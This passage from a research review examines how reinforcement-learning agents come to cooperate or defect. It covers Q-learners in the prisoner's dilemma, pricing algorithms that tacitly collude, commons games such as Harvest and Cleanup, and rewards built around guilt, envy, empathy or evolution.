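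Both players have now cooperated. Their estimate for defecting next is 7 and their estimate for cooperating is 6, so both defect. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting was too high, because the other player always defects at the same moment, so it falls as well. Once it drops below 6, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation. From then on they cooperate in every round, and their estimate for cooperating rises from 6 towards 7.5.

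The outcome depends on the starting estimates. If the estimate of 4 had been 2, the players would never have tried cooperating, and if the estimate of 6 had been 4, they would have kept alternating. Bertrand and colleagues call the required starting values optimistic, meaning higher than what the agents' current behaviour earns. Random starting values may or may not meet this condition.

With exploration, the players still reach cooperation with high probability if both ε and the learning rate α are small enough, although the theorem's definition of cooperation here includes the alternating stage. Cooperation never developed in simulations with ε at 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network, first against a random opponent and then against itself, and it settled on Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

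The shared table is a serious restriction because, without exploration, the two players always make the same move and never learn what defecting against a cooperator earns. Knowing this wouldn't change their behaviour in this example, since a single defection against a Pavlov partner is worth 7.3 in total and continued cooperation is worth 7.5. The proof doesn't cover players with separate tables, but Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which such players also cooperate most of the time, mainly by playing Pavlov.

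### Cooperation without memory

The pairs of Q-learners without memory that Geng and colleagues analysed often cooperated, although they would always have ended up defecting if Q-learning matched the replicator equation exactly. They cooperated because Q-learning corrects only the estimate for the action it has just taken, whereas Cross's rule adjusts the probabilities of all actions after any rewarded round.

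Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out how this leads to cooperation. With ε at 0.1, an agent that prefers defecting cooperates in only 5 percent of rounds, so its estimate for cooperating hardly changes and still reflects the time when both cooperated. This high estimate leads both agents to cooperate again. When occasional experiments later lead one agent to defect, the other soon follows because cooperating with a defector gives a low payoff, and the cycle repeats.

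Banchio and Mantegazza analysed a two-player public goods game with a multiplier g between 1 and 2. They proved that if the two agents start with the same estimates, the cooperative outcome exists only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

When g is 1.5, the game is the pay-1-give-3 game on a different scale, and the formula gives the 42 percent threshold from the opening section. When g is 1.8, the agents would have to explore about 67 percent of the time to be sure of learning that defection is better. Researchers usually set the exploration rate, ε, to 10 percent or less.

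Banchio and Mantegazza also showed that cooperation disappears when an agent can work out what the other action would have earned against the same move by its partner, and so updates its estimates for both actions after every round. Bloembergen and colleagues describe another correction, *frequency-adjusted* Q-learning, in which an agent makes larger updates to its estimates for actions it rarely chooses. In two-player games with two actions, these learners provably settle close to an equilibrium as exploration declines, and the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Memoryless agents therefore cooperate less when they have better information about their own interests, which is strong evidence that they had been cooperating by mistake.

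Both kinds of cooperation may appear in a map, reproduced in a 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues, of how two Q-learners behave at different values of the learning rate α and the discount factor γ, with ε at 0.01. The learners cooperate at a high level when α is low and γ is high, so that they give a lot of weight to past experience and future rewards. They still cooperate somewhat when α is low and γ is also low, which makes them short-sighted. In another region, where new experience quickly overwrites old, they defect completely. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high cooperation to win-stay, lose-shift.

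The dilemma in that map is fairly mild, equivalent to giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 6. In this dilemma, Pavlov deters defection when the discount factor γ is at least 0.2. If the players still cooperate below that value, deterrence can't be the reason, and a learning error like the one Banchio and Mantegazza found seems more likely.

Longer memories can produce other forms of reciprocity. Zheng and colleagues describe work by Su and co-authors, who used reinforcement learning to search for new strategies and found one with two rounds of memory, called memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It outperforms most known strategies in pairwise play and takes over simulated evolving populations.

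### When cooperation is collusion

Two firms that set prices face the same dilemma. In an example from Banchio and Mantegazza, each firm can charge either 0.5 or 2 for the same product, which costs nothing to make. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices match, and the total quantity they buy is 3 minus the lower price. If both firms charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Charging 2 is cooperation in the sense used so far.

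Emilio Calvano and co-authors (2020) let Q-learners set prices in simulated markets. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the agents learned to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other. This behaviour is closer to Pavlov than to the memoryless cycles. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, notes that the learners in those experiments gradually stop exploring, and that under this condition they can't keep prices high unless they remember what the other firm charged.

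In other pricing simulations, high prices look more like mistakes. Banchio and Mantegazza discuss simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which firms settled on high prices when they updated their estimate only for the price they had just charged. Firms that updated their estimates for every price settled on competitive prices, as Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Adopting it raised profit margins only when several competing stations used it. We would expect this if the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other, but we can't tell from profit margins alone whether they were deterring each other or making the same error.

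It would be odd to call any of this prosocial. In the two-price example, charging 2 instead of 0.5 brings the firms 0.75 more between them, but it reduces customers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay, by 2.625. The learning process is the same in both games, and the prisoner's dilemma only looks more benign because it has no customers. An agent that learns to cooperate with its partner learns nothing about the interests of anyone else its actions affect.

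The agent is not generous even towards its partner. Compte points out that a standard Q-learner paired with a player that always cooperates will eventually discover through exploration that defecting earns more, and start defecting. Pavlov exploits such a partner even without further learning. After one accidental defection earns it 4, it repeats the move, and it goes on defecting because the partner keeps cooperating. If being prosocial means accepting a loss to benefit someone else, the agent's cooperation is a strategy rather than a prosocial disposition.

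### How robust the cooperation is

Compte also questions how easily learners reach cooperation. Two agents without memory may cooperate for a long time if they start with favourable estimates. But they can also fall into what Compte calls a Q-trap, where both mostly defect and neither has a reason to stop, given its estimates. They can escape only if both try cooperating at the same time, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0. In the continuous-time version of the model that Banchio and Mantegazza analysed, agents can't experiment simultaneously, so those that start in the trap never leave it.

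Random variation in payoffs makes cooperation harder to sustain, most of all when it affects each player separately, because the players' estimates then diverge and they are less likely to switch together. Most of the results above come from games with fixed payoffs, which people rarely face outside a laboratory.

As a remedy, Compte proposes giving each agent a bias, a fixed bonus that it adds to its estimate for cooperating when it chooses an action. The bonus doesn't change the reward or the estimates. Each player then picks the bonus size that earns it the most in the long run, given the other player's choice.

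In the games Compte studied, even selfish players could do better with a bias towards cooperation than with no bonus or a penalty. The bias sometimes makes an agent cooperate when defecting would earn more, but it also makes the pair less likely to fall into the trap and helps them get out sooner. The benefit has a limit, because a partner without any bias can exploit an agent that always cooperates.

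The Q-learning rule doesn't produce this bias. Compte assumes that players find it by comparing whole agents over long periods, as a company might when it tests two versions of its pricing software, and suggests that a slower evolutionary or learning process could also find it. An agent might never discover within a single lifetime of play that more leniency would benefit it, so selection could favour an inclination to cooperate that the agent would not have learned from its own rewards.

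## Deep reinforcement learning and shared resources, from 2017

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two actions. Cooperation outside the laboratory usually takes longer and needs some skill. People who share a fishery, for example, have to know how to fish and limit their catch day after day. By 2017 neural networks could learn to act directly from images, so researchers began to study dilemmas in which agents move around a map, see only part of it and take about a thousand steps per game.

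Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, set out the idea of a *sequential social dilemma* in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In such a game, cooperation and defection describe an agent's whole policy, often only by degree, rather than any single step. To test whether a game qualifies, the researchers train cooperative and uncooperative policies, play them against each other, and enter the average total rewards in a two-by-two table like the one for the pay-1-give-3 game. The game is a sequential social dilemma if mutual cooperation earns more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited, but agents still have a reason to defect out of greed or fear.

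### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Shooting earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples.

The two agents learned independently, each using its own small neural network to estimate Q-values. They chose their actions from what they currently saw and kept no record of how the other had behaved, so they had little ability to reciprocate. After 40 million steps of training, they fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, the agents left each other alone. Leibo and colleagues count this as cooperation, though an agent can achieve it by ignoring the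 other player.

In the game Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, hunt a third. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures or the reward distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

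Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners and kept the games as they were:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor γ | More shooting | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | Less shooting | Less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | More shooting | Less lone hunting |

A high γ favours aggression in Gathering because the benefit of aggression comes later. An agent gives up time to aim, then collects the extra apples once its rival has gone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, agents need a high γ to cooperate. A high γ favours cooperation only when cooperating means giving up some reward now for more later.

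Larger networks make agents less cooperative in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because the harder skill differs between the games. In Gathering, picking apples in peace is easy, but hitting a moving opponent takes precise aim, which a larger network learns better. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that larger networks were more aggressive in this game however scarce the apples were. In Wolfpack, chasing the prey alone is easy, and coordinating with a partner is harder. A more capable learner is therefore better at difficult skills that earn reward, whether or not those skills are cooperative. A payoff table can't show this, because both games can produce the table of a prisoner's dilemma.

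### A commons that collapses and partly recovers

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of learner in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their game, usually called Harvest or Commons Harvest, has apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot with five or more apples around it has a 10 percent chance of regrowing at each step. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1 percent, and with none it is zero until the game restarts. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a reward of 1, but the patch then produces no more apples for anyone. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps without directly affecting anyone's reward.

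An individual agent's score says little about how a group like this is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The group's total reward per step |
| Equality | 1 if everyone earns the same; 0.25 if one of four agents earns everything |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect apples, which is later if the stock lasts |
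| Peace | The average number of agents in play, as opposed to timed out |

For about the first 900 games, the agents wandered around and picked the apples they came across. The stock stayed healthy only because they were not yet good at finding apples, and efficiency was close to its peak. As they improved, they stripped the map by about the middle of each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random.

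Efficiency and sustainability began to recover from about game 1,500, as agents learned that shooting a competitor with the beam left more apples for themselves. They did this first when apples were scarce and then more generally. Because several agents were timed out at any given time, the apples could grow back. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. In a version without the beam, the agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026) therefore attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

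Agents also developed something like private property. When only one of twelve agents could shoot, it guarded a small territory, harvested its apples sustainably and collected more than the others, who generally depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve could shoot and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend a region took most of the apples for a long time. The agents' harvests were more equal on maps with more entrances or no walls.

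People in similar laboratory games and some lobster fishers have also divided a resource into territories. But people can bargain over boundaries and appeal to officials, and these agents could not. The agents' solution also wasn't the best available to them. Late in training, an agent always earned more by shooting, but the group did best when seven of its members didn't shoot.

### Selfish agents in Harvest and Cleanup

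Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced the time-out beam in Harvest with the same 50-to-1 fine that Wang and colleagues used. The change matters for selfish agents because a fined competitor stays on the map, so fining it doesn't free up any apples.

They also introduced Cleanup, in which five agents eat apples from a field. Waste builds up in a river and slows the apples' growth more and more, until it stops completely at a certain level of waste. Agents can clear waste, but they earn nothing for it and can't pick apples while they are at the river. Each game starts with waste just above the level that stops growth, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans.

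To check the incentives, Hughes and colleagues made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to get them to clean. A free rider in a group with four cleaners earned more than it would have as a fifth cleaner. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern of incentives among human players.

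Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary self-interested agents with an actor-critic method, which learns a policy together with an estimate of how much reward to expect. These agents failed in both games. They were also tested in a version of the dictator game, where one player can press a button to send its uneaten apples to another. Their reward did not depend on how many apples the other player had. Unlike most people, they gave nothing, even in a variant where the button gave the other player extra apples without reducing the agent's own supply.

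Newer learning methods have not changed this. Mohamed and colleagues provide recent figures for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that improves the policy in small, limited steps. The table compares agents that learn only from their own reward with the best-performing group whose members were also rewarded for others' gains, at settings chosen for total reward:

| Game | Own reward only | Others' rewards added |
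|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, 5 agents | 248 | 1,530 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | 744 |

The selfish agents in Harvest all earned similarly little, about 30 apples each, and the poorest earned 28. Results in Clean Up varied widely between the eight runs. The 95 percent interval for the average is about 50 to 450, so some groups presumably learned to clean a little. Selfish agents also did worst in smaller groups, in the two-player Cleanup experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

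### Three causes of failure

Selfish learners may fail to cooperate because cooperation doesn't increase their own reward, because they never discover how to do it, or because the other agents keep changing while they learn.

The clearest evidence about incentives comes from Escape Room, another game in the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. Five agents can each stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and everyone at the door earns 10, so the group can earn 17 by having three pull and two leave. If all five chose at random, then about one time in seven at least three would pull while at least one other went to the door, so the agents have plenty of chances to see that cooperation works. They still learned not to pull, and earned about 0, because an agent that pulls loses 1 and only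 the agents at the door gain. They also have no record of earlier games, so an agent can't insist on its turn at the door.

When Perolat and colleagues gave a single agent its own patch of apples, it learned to harvest sustainably. This kind of learner could therefore manage the resource, which is further evidence for the role of incentives. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained the same PPO learner on either individual or shared rewards in a range of these games. Individual rewards often led to lower returns for the group.

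Comparisons of this kind don't completely isolate the effect of incentives, because a shared reward also makes cooperation easier to discover. In Cleanup, a selfish agent receives no reward until it has cleared enough waste for apples to grow, walked to the field and found an apple that nobody else has eaten. It then has to connect that reward with cleaning it did much earlier. An agent rewarded for others' apples receives a reward as soon as anyone eats one. Wolfpack shows more directly that cooperation can be hard to discover. Agents with smaller networks hunted alone more often, even when the bonus for joint captures was large enough that hunting together gave both wolves more reward.

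The third problem is that each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners learned to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat partner but had trouble doing so with one another. In Harvest, all the agents became better at finding apples, and as a result each ended up with fewer.

Whether agents recover from such a collapse depends on the learning method. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced Perolat's collapse and recovery with deep Q-learning. PPO agents in the same game, also equipped with a time-out beam, over-harvested and never recovered with any settings or training length the researchers tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that this is because a deep Q-learner keeps a store of old experience, while PPO learns only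 from recent games, which contain nothing but over-harvesting once every agent does it. Even recovery through exclusion is therefore less general than the 2017 experiments implied.

### How many neighbours

Agents that deal with many others should find cooperation harder, and two recent studies of the prisoner's dilemma on networks bear this out.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks. Each repeatedly played a randomly chosen neighbour, knowing only that neighbour's last move. The game was equivalent to choosing whether to give up 1 point so that the other player receives 5. On random networks where agents had more than about six neighbours on average, most runs ended with every agent defecting.

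Their explanation is that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same one twice in a row, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor, γ. In this game, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner stops being worthwhile when γ falls below 0.2, which is again the ratio of cost to benefit. The number of neighbours can't be the only cause, because defection also increased when Son and colleagues rewired networks to create shortcuts without adding links. Agents exploited by a neighbour learn to defect and then exploit their own neighbours, so defection can spread without imitation, and shortcuts let it spread faster.

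Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 table-based Q-learners on a grid and let each see how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round. Cooperation was most common with three neighbours, though still modest in a mild dilemma equivalent to giving up 1 point to give another agent 11. With one neighbour, agents almost always defected, perhaps because the agent each one drew as its neighbour had usually drawn someone else, so an agent's behaviour had little effect on how others treated it. With twelve, agents kept switching between cooperation and defection and never settled on a stable policy.

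On networks where a few agents, called hubs, have far more links than the rest, the hubs almost never cooperated. In evolutionary models where players copy successful neighbours, hubs are instead the main support for cooperation. Ku and colleagues attribute this reversal to agents learning from their own rewards rather than copying others.

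## Rewards that include other agents, written by hand or evolved, from 2018

Selfish agents failed in Cleanup and Harvest largely because cooperating did not increase their own reward. One remedy is to change the reward so that an agent also gains when others do.

In the pay-1-give-3 game, suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other player's. Cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 3, so it changes the agent's reward by 3w − 1, whatever the other player does. The agent does better by cooperating once w exceeds 1/3. With w at 0.5, its rewards are:

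| Your reward | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| You defect | 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more in both columns, so the agent doesn't need a memory, a future with the same partner or the threat of punishment to cooperate.

Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold because the helper again bears the whole cost while only a fraction of the benefit counts. That fraction is r for a gene and w for a learner.

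In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) trained 64 Q-learners, each with a different list of six "genes". Each agent's reward included its opponent's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. The agents could recognise opponents but not see their genes, and their discount factor was 0, so they had no incentive to reciprocate. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above the ratio of cost to benefit, whether they started as cooperators or defectors. Without the opponent's payoff in their reward, they all defected.

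This measure overstates relatedness. Each gene came in two variants, so two lists picked at random match in half their places on average, whereas Hamilton's r is close to zero for strangers.

### Envy and guilt

An agent with w above 1/3 cooperates even with a partner that always defects. People are usually less forgiving, and in 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that what many of them dislike is inequality. Hughes and colleagues turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learners. If r₁ to r_N are the payoffs of N players, player i receives

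U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The α term is a penalty for being behind others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt.

In the pay-1-give-3 game, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and ends up 4 ahead, so its reward is 4 − 4β, compared with 3 for cooperating. Guilt therefore makes it cooperate with a cooperator if β is above 1/4. Against a defector, it still does better to defect, so two guilty agents can keep defecting against each other. Envy makes being exploited even worse, which gives the agent a reason to punish, if the game allows that, but no reason to cooperate.

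In Cleanup and Harvest, agents receive rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals in which older rewards fade. They got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Even a small β adds up, because the penalty applies at every step while an agent is ahead. If the total fades by 2.5 percent per step, an agent that gets one apple ahead of everyone else loses about 2 in total before discounting, or twice what the apple was worth.

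The two terms worked in different games:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Two of the five agents clean steadily and the group collects far more | A small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No improvement | More apples and a longer-lasting stock, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its lead most quickly by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. But most of the group must be guilty for this to work, since selfish agents can exploit a guilty minority. In Harvest, the best action for a guilty agent is much less obvious, because the effect of leaving an apple depends on which other apples are nearby. Envious agents in Harvest fined whoever got ahead, which discouraged over-harvesting as it happened, but the group lost much of its reward to these fines.

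Envious agents did worse in a later experiment. When Mohamed and colleagues gave the same kind of reward to seven PPO agents in Harvest, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's average total was −1,935. Selfish agents did far better. Envy can evidently do more harm than good, depending on the learner and the settings.

Part of the benefit comes from timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, the improvement disappeared in both games. A selfish agent has to learn that stripping a patch of apples now will leave it short of apples hundreds of steps later. Guilt and envy penalize the act immediately, which makes cooperation easier to learn as well as more rewarding.

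Hughes and colleagues also tested the agents outside these games. In their version of the dictator game, selfish agents gave nothing, while guilty agents gave away apples even though this could only reduce their own supply. Envious agents used a different button, which removed a richer player's uncollected apples without gaining them anything. An envious agent may preserve a shared resource, but only as a side effect of holding back whoever is ahead.

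### Sharing the gains and sharing the work

Rewarding agents for their combined total doesn't lead them to share the work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes experiments with pairs of agents in a difficult version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time. When both agents received the average of their rewards, one agent did all the cleaning while the other ate, and this happened in all ten runs. With inequity aversion, both agents cleaned in two of ten runs.

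A third reward combined concern for the partner with concern for equality:

u = (0.3 · own^0.2 + 0.7 · other^0.2)^5

Here "own" and "other" are the rewards each agent goes on to collect. If the agent gets ten apples and its partner gets none, u is about 0.02, but if they get five each, u is 5. With this reward, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and the pairs collected about 70 percent more than pairs that shared a group reward. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion and none for the group reward.

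Mohamed and colleagues saw the same split in larger groups. In Clean Up, the groups that gathered the most apples had members who were rewarded for one another's gains. The two poorest agents in these groups did 96 percent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing.

Rewarding equality also works poorly when agents start from unequal positions. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The low earners fell behind whatever they did. With inequity aversion, they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. With another reward that penalised departures from an equal split, they used the beam mainly against the high earners, because this narrowed the gap.

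Demir and colleagues fixed this by measuring each agent's running total against its own range:

(current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

Agents then compared these scaled values. The low earners stopped singling out the high earners, and the apples lasted longer. But the change also builds in a moral judgement, because two agents now count as equal when both are doing as well as they can, even if one can never earn more than a third as much as the other. Some people would call that fair and others would say it ignores the injustice, and training the agents doesn't show which view is right.

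### Taking the weights from people

Researchers usually choose α, β or w by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to measure a weight in people. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. When the partner lost, participants' happiness fell by an estimated 1.118 points more if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had.

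Mehta and Shah then trained agents on a similar task. An agent that picked the lottery received a penalty of w times the amount by which its partner's payment fell short of the lottery's average.

| Weight w | Safe choices when a partner is affected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 15 percent |
| 1 | 40 percent |
| 1.118 | 46 percent |
| People | 48 percent |

The match is close, but it is weak evidence that the agents have a human amount of guilt. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt, and each row for the agents comes from a single training run. The 1.118 is also in points of happiness, while the penalty is in units of payment, so there is no reason the two should be equal. People may also choose the safe payment simply because they dislike risk.

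*Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) made a broader comparison using the trust game. An investor receives ten coins and gives some of them to a trustee, who gets three times that number and can return as many as they like. They play five rounds. A trustee who returns coins in the last round can't be doing so to win further investment in the same game.

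The 198 human participants played against software that responded to generosity with generosity. Those who said they had tried to get a high score for both players were 16 percentage points less likely to keep nearly everything on the last turn than those who had played for themselves. Duggins and colleagues then trained two kinds of agent. Some agents of each kind had a reward that included the opponent's coins and a penalty for inequality. These agents were also less likely than others of their kind to keep nearly everything on the last turn, by 34 percentage points for one kind and 22 for the other.

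Adding these terms therefore changes agents in the same direction that caring about both scores seems to change people. But the agents with the added terms didn't fit prosocial participants' choices significantly better than the selfish agents did. They also needed 200 to 400 games to settle on a strategy, compared with about 15 for people.

### Seeing a need and being affected by it

All these rewards require the agent to have some information about how others are doing. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) separated that information from the motive to act on it.

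Their simplest experiment was modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. The partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The game ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

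The possessor's reward comes from homeostasis, the regulation of its own internal state. A number D, called its drive, is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low, and the agent earns reward whenever D falls. Yoshida and Man linked the two agents by changing the drive to

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner

with w at 0.5. They compared four conditions:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's energy enters its drive | Result |
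|---|---|---|---|
| No link | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Does not learn to help |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner needs it |

A weight of 0.5 is enough to make the possessor pass food when its own energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing lowers the shared drive by about 1.5, while giving up the meal leaves the possessor with a 10 percent chance of losing about 3, an expected loss of roughly 0.3. If both have low energy, eating lowers the drive by 3 and passing by only 1.5, so the possessor feeds itself first.

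The cognitive condition was almost certain to fail in this game, because the partner's energy has no effect on the possessor's reward. In a second, more informative game, both agents could move around a field, gather food and feed each other, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A selfish agent therefore had some reason to keep its partner alive. Even so, agents helped only when their drives were linked. One likely reason is that accidents were rare. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives most weight to roughly the next 100 steps, and its chance of an accident in that time was about 5 percent.

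Outside a simulation, nobody can read another's energy level directly, so Yoshida and Man also made the agents infer it. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, like a facial expression. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own display, then applied the same method to its partner's. In a game where the possessor had to carry food across a row of squares, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the possessor only observed its partner's inferred energy, and for 2,100 to 2,800 steps when that energy also entered its drive.

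Mohamed and colleagues used the same idea in the games described in the previous section. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used what it had learned to estimate other agents' rewards from what it saw them do. An agent that had received 10 for walking through the door in Escape Room could therefore estimate the benefit to another agent that did the same. With some ways of using these estimates, five agents earned the full 17 available, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

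In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards, if they also predicted each agent's upcoming rewards. The poorest member of the group then received more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were misleading because a cleaner looks worse off than an agent that has just eaten, even though the cleaner's work will soon bring it apples too. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. In Harvest, the best agents using estimates collected twice as much as selfish agents, but groups that saw the true rewards collected even more.

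This method assumes that all agents want the same things. Mohamed and colleagues also tested groups in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents with the ordinary value couldn't detect the difference, but even agents that saw the true rewards didn't adjust the division for it.

### Whether selection can write the reward

In every experiment described so far, a designer decided that an agent should benefit when others do. One could object that the resulting cooperation is unsurprising because the designers built it in. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that training agents on the group's total reward assumes away the problem of how altruism emerges in individuals.

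The outcomes were less predictable than the objection implies. Agents that shared a group reward left the work to one member, and agents that disliked inequality sometimes stopped moving. The experiments also show that the learning method itself doesn't prevent cooperation, since similar learners cooperate when their reward changes. But the objection is right on its main point, that these agents didn't develop a concern for others by pursuing an ordinary reward.

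People didn't choose what they find rewarding either. If natural selection gave them sympathy, perhaps it could give a learning agent a reward that includes other agents. Wang and colleagues tested this with the population of 50 agents mentioned in the opening section.

Each agent had two neural networks. The policy network chose its actions. A much smaller reward network took in the recent rewards of all five players in a game and produced a number, which the agent added to its own reward. The process worked at two speeds:

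1. Five agents played a game of Cleanup or Harvest, and each policy network learned from the environment's reward plus the number from the reward network.
2. After at least 4 million steps, selection began to replace networks that scored badly with slightly altered copies of those that scored well.

The scores used for selection counted only apples and fines. If they had included the added number, a reward network could have succeeded simply by producing large numbers.

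Wang and colleagues varied who played together and how they selected the reward networks:

| Players in a game | Reward network | Selected on | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One for each agent | The agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similar in cooperativeness | None | – | Same as the first row |
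| Similar in cooperativeness | One for each agent | The agent's own score | Very high in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players | The group's total score | About as high as the row above |

In Harvest, a group gets 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The last two arrangements did about as well as the inequity aversion Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

In the pay-1-give-3 game, selection alone removes caring agents if matching is random. A caring agent with w at 0.5 always cooperates, and a selfish agent always defects. If they meet, the caring agent gets 0 and the selfish one gets 4. Under random matching, both types are equally likely to meet a caring partner, so the caring agent gets 1 less on average.

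Now suppose caring agents are more likely than selfish ones to meet a caring partner, and let m be the difference between the two probabilities. The average advantage of caring becomes 3m − 1, so selection favours caring if m is above 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule again, with r in Smith's broader sense. Selection will produce a reward with w above 1/3 only if something already returns the benefits of caring to those who care, at a rate also above 1/3.

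In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues matched agents by cooperativeness, ranking them by how much they had cleaned in the last game and grouping similar agents together. Matching did not help without a reward network, presumably because the agents still had no reason to learn to clean. It also required an accurate record of who had cooperated, which animals and people often lack.

Sharing a reward network avoids the need for a record. All five players in a game have the same reward network, so one that gives weight to other players' rewards never competes with selfish players in its own game, and its selection depends on what the whole group earns. The policy networks still compete on individual scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network might correspond to a cultural norm, which can spread when the groups that hold it succeed. This is close to the theory of Richerson and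 colleagues.

The evolved reward networks differed between the two games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as a simple one that made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, the network had two large components with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to respond to over-harvesting.

This answers the objection only in part, because although nobody wrote concern for others into the reward, the experimenters chose to group cooperative agents together or to select on the group's total. When they did neither, selection produced little or no cooperation. In human evolution, kinship, partner choice or competition between groups would have had to create similar conditions, and the experiment doesn't show which of them did.

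### Learning to cooperate without knowing who is a friend

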